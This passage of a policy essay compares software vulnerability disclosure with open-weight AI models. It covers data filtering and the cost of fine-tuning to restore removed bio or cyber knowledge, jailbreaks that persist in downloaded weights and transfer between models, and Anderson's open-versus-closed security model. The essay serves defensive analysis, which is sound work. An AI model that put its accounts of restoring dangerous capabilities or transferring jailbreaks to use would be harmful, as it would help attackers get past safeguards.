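In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single 10,000-step run of this attack takes about 10 hours on one high-end chip and costs roughly $50. This assumes the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands, but argue that good data may be harder to get. The project that produced the biology test and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000, though it also covered other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting comparable data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous data could be even harder to collect.

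That is a real obstacle for one person working alone. But if a well-funded group restores the knowledge and publishes the altered weights, everyone else can download them for free, as people already do with models whose refusals have been removed.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting the properties of such proteins, with the largest losses in the largest models. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took $47 to $79 of computing time, three to six times as much as for a model about a fifth of the size. If that trend continued, restoring a model with 100 billion weights might cost a few thousand dollars, which many criminal groups could afford.

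Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the information. The *Deep Ignorance* models answered questions well when given the relevant text, as a model that can search the web would be. Adding a second defense after training helped, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. They point out that an attacker who can find the text could also read it without a model, so the model may provide limited extra help.

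Filtering training data also doesn't seem to change a model's tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests, since neither requires special knowledge. It can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents. The experiments were limited to small models without chatbot training, and they used a multiple-choice test instead of real tasks.

Stronger methods may make removed knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during the main training of a model with 1 billion weights, instead of only leaving out the texts. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, the computing cost would rise to about $1,000. The need for more data would be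 a much greater obstacle for an attacker who had trouble finding enough.

### Moonshot's hacking data

Moonshot has applied a similar idea to a model near the frontier. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company's models got better at exploiting vulnerabilities with more training, although Moonshot hadn't set out to teach them hacking. The company traced the improvement to security texts in a middle stage of training and security tasks in the later practice stage. It removed both from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and kept the general coding material.

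The company then compared the released model with a build that had kept the security data. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. The build with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%.

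The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still succeeds 81% of the time. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The score therefore rose by 48 percentage points from one model to the next, instead of the 57 it would have risen without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

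Moonshot's stated aim is also fairly modest: to avoid publishing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to a Reuters report by Eduardo Baptista (2026). By Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scores 85.7% on the same test, so the removal took K3.1 Pro from just above this competitor to just below it. A company that follows this rule can publish a more dangerous model each time somebody else does.

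Outsiders can't check the comparison, because Moonshot hasn't published the test. They can examine the released model, whose weights were available by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). But they would also need the build that kept the data to find out what removing it achieved.

Two differences suggest a smaller and less durable effect than in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it starts with whatever K3 had learned about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills than knowledge about pathogens is. A model that understands code well enough to repair it will understand many of the ways it can break, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem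 for data filtering. Users could also fine-tune the released weights on security data again, and the 81.0% doesn't measure how well the model would do after that.

Moonshot also released K3.1 Pro in stages, which may prove more useful. It offered the model on its own servers in late October and published the weights less than two weeks later. Until then the model was in effect closed, and Moonshot could have repaired any failure for all users. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases. But Anthropic needed 18 days to repair one narrow jailbreak with the government's help, so less than two weeks leaves little time to find a serious failure, retrain the model and test it again.

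### Software that nobody updates

The closest software parallel to a downloaded model is an old program that nobody updates. Such a program may have no maintainer left to write a fix, as with the abandoned GitHub projects, or a fix may exist but not reach users, as with dompdf. Publishing a flaw in such a program helps attackers for years, and so does publishing a jailbreak for weights that can't change.

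A vendor can patch software it no longer supports. Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014 but released a patch for it in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware was spreading. The patch was useful because people still running Windows XP were potential victims and had a reason to install it.

With open-weight models, the people who keep the old version may be the attackers. Suppose 10,000 machines run a vulnerable program and 95% of the owners install the patch. Attackers now have 500 targets instead of 10,000, so the danger has fallen by about 95%. Now suppose 10,000 people have copies of an open-weight model, and 100 of them want harmful help. The developer releases a safer version, and 95% of the honest users switch to it. The number of old copies in use falls from 10,000 to 595, but those 595 include all 100 copies held by people who want harmful help. The update rate would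 be high in both cases.

The owner of an old computer can disconnect it from the internet or replace it, but someone who might be attacked with the help of an open-weight model has no access to the attacker's copy. They can only strengthen their own defenses, for instance by patching the vulnerabilities the model is likely to find.

The dangers from vulnerable software and from open-weight models with failed safeguards both shrink with age, but for different reasons. Old software becomes less dangerous as people throw out the machines that run it. An old model becomes less important as better tools appear, but it can still do everything it could when it was released, including any harmful tasks, such as explaining how to make a weapon.

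The parallel works well for one group, the many businesses that build open-weight models into products such as customer service chatbots. Their customers sometimes try to jailbreak the models, and the businesses want the safeguards to work. Like a company running an old web server, they have to hear about the problem, obtain the new version, check that it doesn't break their product and install it. The software record suggests that many will be slow.

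### Are open-weight failures repaired as quickly?

The third prediction was that open products get fixes at least as fast as closed ones. The first half of the test is how long the developer takes to release a fix, and the evidence on this is thin. Anthropic had a fix within 18 days of the suspension, while DeepSeek had apparently not fixed a public jailbreak by the time it released its next model. But these two companies have very different policies, and one of them was under a government order. Closed developers can also be slow. For example, SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to the report of a universal jailbreak. An open-weight developer could technically retrain its model or update its own filters as quickly as a closed one, so the developer's policy may well matter more than openness here, as it did for software.

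The second half of the test is how long the failure remains usable, and the prediction from software vulnerability statistics is wrong about this for private copies. Anthropic ended public access to the Fable 5 jailbreak in a single evening. Once weights are published, the developer cannot end access to a jailbreak in private copies, however fast or conscientious it is.

The answer also depends on what counts as a repair. Schryen counted a vulnerability as patched once the vendor released a patch, whether or not users installed it. By that standard, an open-weight developer that publishes a safer version has repaired the failure, and could score as well as any closed company. The standard is tolerable for software because most users eventually want the patch. For open-weight models, it would count a failure as repaired even though every attacker who had kept the old weights could still use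 them. Releasing a safer version does even less against safeguard removal, since an attacker could download that version and remove its safeguards too.

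## Why might openness cancel out in software, and does it do so for model weights?

Under ideal conditions, access to source code helps testers and attackers equally, so open and closed software should end up equally secure. This holds only if users receive a fix for every fault that testers find. An attacker who keeps a copy of a model's weights has no reason to install fixes, so later testing doesn't make that copy safer. Open weights help defenders mostly by letting them improve other models.

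### Anderson's argument

Schryen found no consistent difference in how often vulnerabilities became public in open and closed software. A possible explanation is that making vulnerabilities easier or harder to find affects attackers and defenders equally, as the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002).

The argument starts with how testing improves a program. If a fault turns up on average r times per hour of testing, the chance that testers still haven't found it after t hours is e^(−rt), so it adds re^(−rt) to the program's expected failure rate. Common faults add little because testers have probably removed them, and very rare ones because they hardly ever turn up. A fault adds the most, about 0.37/t, when r = 1/t. A program that began with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most 0.37N/t.

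That is an upper limit. Anderson cites a proof that in large programs the actual failure rate is also roughly K/t over a wide range of testing times t, where K depends on the quality of the original code, so doubling the testing time roughly halves the failure rate.

Suppose that publishing the source code makes faults λ times easier to find. Each hour of testing is then as effective as λ hours without the code, which would lower the rate to K/(λt). But attackers can also read the code and search λ times as fast, so they succeed at a rate of λ × K/(λt), which is K/t again.

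In an example with invented numbers, testers have spent 100,000 hours on a closed program, and K is 10. The failure rate is 10/100,000, so an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a vulnerability. If the program had been open, with λ at 4, the testers would have removed more faults, and an attacker without the code would need 40,000 hours to find one of the remaining faults. But the attacker has the code and works four times as fast, so they need 10,000 hours, the same as for the closed program.

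Anderson argues that a closed-source vendor gains little from being able to read its own code when attackers can't, because outsiders soon do far more testing than the vendor's staff. Suppose the vendor's staff do the first 1,000 hours of testing with the code, which count as 4,000 hours without it, and outsiders do another 96,000 hours without the code. The total still counts as 100,000 hours, and an attacker still needs 10,000. If everyone had the code, the attacker would need 9,700 hours, so the vendor's private access makes a difference of only 3%.

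### What the argument assumes

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* lists the assumptions behind this equivalence. The program must have enough faults for averages to be meaningful, the faults must be independent, and people must find them at random. Someone must fix each fault as soon as it is found, without adding new ones.

Anderson didn't believe real software meets these conditions. He meant the theorem to direct attention to the ways in which it doesn't, since any lasting difference between open and closed systems has to come from them. One is the quality of testing. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable, but each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson inferred that Linux made up the gap through better code or more effective testers.

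A large number of rare faults also favors attackers, whether or not the system is open. If a program has a million faults, each of which turns up once in a billion hours, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 faults, so the chance that the attacker's fault is among them is 0.1%. Jailbreaks may resemble this case, since FAR.AI's 67 techniques can be combined in hundreds of millions of ways. But many combinations are variations on the same idea, and a developer can sometimes block a whole class of them at once.

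The assumption about fixes also fails in software. Anderson cites a study of IBM mainframes in which the company fixed operating-system faults the eighth time customers reported them, and notes that most network attacks used published vulnerabilities that already had patches. But these failures only delay the benefit of testing, which users get once they install the patch.

### A copy that nobody fixes

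Anderson's model is about software, and the following extension to downloaded weights is new and untested. The only assumption that changes is that an attacker downloads the weights on release day and never updates them.

The developer has the weights before release whether or not it publishes them, so its own testing is equally effective in both cases. If it tests for s hours, this is equivalent to λs hours of testing without the weights. On release day, the failure rate is K/(λs) for attackers who can only send prompts and λ times as high, or K/s, for attackers who have the weights. Outsiders then start testing, and their findings improve the closed model and any later open version. The attacker's copy doesn't change, so its failure rate stays at K/s.

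The table uses the same invented numbers as before. It shows how long an attacker needs to find a working attack.

| System | On release day | After 96,000 hours of outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| Closed software or closed model, with every fault fixed | 400 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Open-source software, with every patch installed | 100 hours | 9,700 hours |
| Attacker's copy of open weights | 100 hours | 100 hours |

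Open-source software starts out easier to attack than closed software but becomes almost as hard to attack, because its users benefit from everyone's testing. But publication makes the copied model four times as easy to attack on the first day, and by the end it is 100 times as easy to attack as the closed model.

The real difference could be smaller, because the first row assumes perfect repairs. Developers of closed models usually block a technique without removing its cause, so the time needed to attack their models probably rises much more slowly than in the table. The difference could also be larger, because the calculation covers only jailbreaks, and an attacker who removes the safeguards doesn't need to search for a fault.

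Openness can still help defenders as much as attackers when businesses build open weights into their products. These businesses want the safeguards to work and will install improved versions, so they benefit from outside testing as users of open-source software do.

### How often do two people find the same fault?

Fixing a vulnerability hinders attackers only if they would otherwise have found it. Rescorla doubted that they usually would, and therefore argued against disclosure.

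Suppose a well-meaning researcher discovers a vulnerability. If the researcher discloses it, attackers learn of it and do damage, C, before everyone has patched. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no damage unless an attacker finds the same vulnerability, which has probability p. The attacker then does extra damage, S, in secret before the vulnerability becomes public and causes C anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if p(S + C) is greater than C. For example, if secret attacks do half as much damage as public ones, p has to be above two-thirds.

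Rescorla thought p was far lower than that. Even on assumptions chosen to favor disclosure, people took about 2.5 years to find half of a program's vulnerabilities, and the data were consistent with no decline in the number left to find. With so many left, two people would seldom find the same one. When a critic on a mailing list objected that experience suggested the opposite, Rescorla conceded that how often people rediscover vulnerabilities was "certainly an open question."

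In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to estimate how often different people find the same vulnerability. Of the 182 vulnerabilities that Microsoft credited to outside finders, 14 (7.7%) had been reported independently by at least two people. The true share was probably higher, because the bulletins could include a second discovery only if it came while Microsoft was still preparing the patch.

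Ozment also suggests that different people find the same vulnerabilities because they use similar tools, concentrate on the parts of a program that matter most for security, and often look for other examples when someone describes a new kind of fault. If so, AI tools may make rediscovery more common, since many people now search the same code with the same few models.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate in a larger study, *Taking Stock*. Of the more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the study, independent parties had rediscovered 12.7%, with rates ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. These figures correct the paper's first version, which had counted some automatically generated duplicates in Chrome's records as separate discoveries.

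Rediscovery is evidently too common to ignore, but this doesn't refute Rescorla's conclusion. If the chance of rediscovery, p, is 12.7%, disclosure reduces damage only if secret attacks are almost seven times as harmful as public ones. But the chance of rediscovery over a vulnerability's whole life must be higher, and Rescorla's formula leaves out the pressure disclosure puts on vendors to write patches.

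Silence and disclosure both look worse when the fault is in a private copy of a model. Silence offers less protection because the fault remains for as long as anyone keeps the copy, so others have unlimited time to find it. Disclosure doesn't lead to a repair of that copy. Disclosing a jailbreak in open weights helps the developer improve the next version and helps everyone who updates, but it also helps every attacker who keeps the old version.

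### Jailbreaks that work on several models

AI models have a version of this problem that is rarer in software, because a jailbreak found on one model may work on a separately trained one. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often this happens.

The researchers used 150 small models of about a billion weights each. The models came from 25 collections of training data, with three separate training runs on each collection. The researchers then gave two copies of the model from each run the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order. They tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

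The table compares pairs of models. A correlation of 1 means the prompts that often work on one model also often work on the other, and 0 means there is no relationship. The last column shows how often the most effective tenth of the prompts for one model work on the other, relative to how often they work on the first.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Relative success of the best prompts |
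|---|---|---|
| The same main training run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 91.9% |

The paper emphasizes the drop from the first row to the second because it means that testing one model reveals less than people assume about another model trained in the same way. The last column matters more to an attacker, because the best prompts lost only about 8% of their success even on a model trained on different data in a separate run.

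Models from different companies probably have less in common than these did. All 150 had the same basic design and learned to refuse from the same safety examples. The main measure also counted any answer that wasn't a refusal, even if it wouldn't have helped an attacker. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) covers a more varied set of 20 open-weight models from three families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights. Jailbreaks carried over better between models that represented information more similarly internally, though some strong jailbreaks also carried over between dissimilar models.

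Both studies used only models with downloadable weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that attacks developed with access to one model's weights can work on other models, sometimes unrelated ones. It concludes that publishing weights may make every model less safe, including those whose developers published nothing. The CERT note on two jailbreaks is further evidence that the same attack can work on many companies' chatbots, although it doesn't report that anyone developed either jailbreak on open weights.

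An attacker who practices on a similar open-weight model gains part of Anderson's factor λ against a closed model, and can practice without sending the closed model's developer any suspicious requests. But a jailbreak that carries over still has to get past the closed model's external filters. For example, FAR.AI's mostly public techniques produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

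Developers of closed models can run the same experiments on open weights and prepare for the attacks. Jailbreaks that transfer to closed models therefore do the most harm when a developer has weak filters or doesn't follow the research.

### Are software's disclosure norms right for AI?

AI researchers borrowed arguments from software security long before models could help with serious attacks. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published it to show that the delay was futile. One of them criticized the delay of several months by pointing out that people who find software vulnerabilities often wait only about a month before making them public.

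Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, object to this kind of reasoning. In their view, whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can find and distribute a fix. These criteria tend to favor disclosing software vulnerabilities, because attackers may well find them independently, a patch often takes only weeks to write, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

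Publishing a weakness helps defenders less in some other fields than in software, because the weakness is harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility, because owners could defend themselves only by replacing their locks, which was expensive. Many misuses of AI are similarly hard to defend against. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

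They write that patches fully resolve a vulnerability and are easy to spread, but some patches are incomplete and many users take months to install them, so the contrast is smaller than they suggest. A difference remains because the owner of an unpatched computer can install the patch at any time, while the target of a fake phone call has no equivalent fix.

Their framework also helps show that published weights most benefit people who can use them but couldn't have produced them. A criminal group that can rent servers but can't afford to train a frontier model gains a great deal from somebody else's weights, while a government that can train its own gains little.

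### The record of secrecy

Supporters of openness can reply that hiding a system has often failed to protect it. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Hall and colleagues trace modern security practice back to this principle. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. Depending on secrecy is dangerous because designers who expect nobody to look become careless, and attackers can still find hidden flaws.

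Anderson gives an example from banking. Banks used special processors to protect the PINs of cash machine customers, and for about 20 years few people outside the payment industry paid attention to their design. After the first published attacks in late 2000, researchers soon found many more, and the processors became largely ineffective. In February 2003, Citibank obtained a court order against the reporting of cash machine vulnerabilities that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed at a trial. The researchers had rushed to publish a report just before the hearing, and it was downloaded more than 110,000 times.

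These examples are a strong argument against hiding how safeguards work and how often they fail, but a weaker one for publishing weights. The banks' customers were safer once the banks knew about the faults and could replace the equipment, but nobody can replace an attacker's copy of a model. A company can describe its safeguards, publish its test results and invite people to attack the model without letting anyone download it. Keeping the weights private also lets the company see requests, block them and close accounts. A good cipher works without such controls, even if the enemy owns the machine, but no developer has shown that a model's safeguards can work once an attacker has the weights.

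Private weights carry one of the risks that Kerckhoffs described. If somebody stole the weights, a company whose safeguards depend on its servers would lose all those safeguards at once.

### What defenders gain from open weights

Outsiders can use open weights to study safeguards in ways that a closed model doesn't allow. Chang, Kuo and colleagues, for example, could compare separate training runs only because another group had published the weights from all of them. Zingg and colleagues write that researchers learned much of what they know about the weaknesses of language models by studying open weights, then applied that work to closed models.

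Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that companies regularly retire closed models, so other researchers can't repeat earlier experiments. A company's safety filters can also block some research, such as a simulation of how people insult each other online.

Even so, Zingg and colleagues judge that openness currently favors attackers overall. Besides the difficulty of repair, they point out that finding a jailbreak now depends mainly on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and attackers may be willing to use more because they benefit directly. They also question whether openness lets users check what they are getting. Anyone can rebuild an open-source program from its code and check that it matches the official version bit for bit, but training a model again on the same data doesn't give the same weights. Users therefore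 can't confirm that a model came from the published data, even if they can afford to retrain it. Zingg and colleagues limit their judgment to current methods, and a cheap, lasting way to repair models would weaken it.

The classic argument for openness still applies to the ordinary code around a model. Some models on public platforms come with malicious programs for loading the model or its data, which reviewers can find by reading the code.

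### Marginal risk

An attack that takes 100 hours instead of 10,000 matters only if it gives the attacker something useful. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, which is how much open weights add to the risk from closed models and older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. An analyst specifies the threat, examines the existing risk and the existing defenses, gives evidence of what open weights add, considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

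Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies hadn't clearly assessed marginal risk. This gap in the evidence didn't show that the risk was low, and they expected the risk to change as models improved. Marginal risk is still the right thing to assess for a new release, but their findings don't carry over to 2026 because they date from February 2024, long before GLM-5.3 came close to a restricted model's record at building exploits.

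They also argue that open weights could make society more resilient. If many products depend on one model, a single weakness can affect all of them, as happened when the Meltdown and Spectre attacks exposed computers with the same kinds of processor. Because anyone can customize an open-weight model, its copies might behave differently enough that one weakness would not affect them all.

For jailbreaks, the results from the 150 small models are evidence against this hope. Two models from the same main training run had almost exactly the same weaknesses after separate rounds of safety training. The rounds used the same examples in a different order, so businesses that customize a model more heavily may end up with weaknesses that vary more. But a thousand chatbots made with light changes to one popular open-weight model would probably be vulnerable to many of the same jailbreaks.
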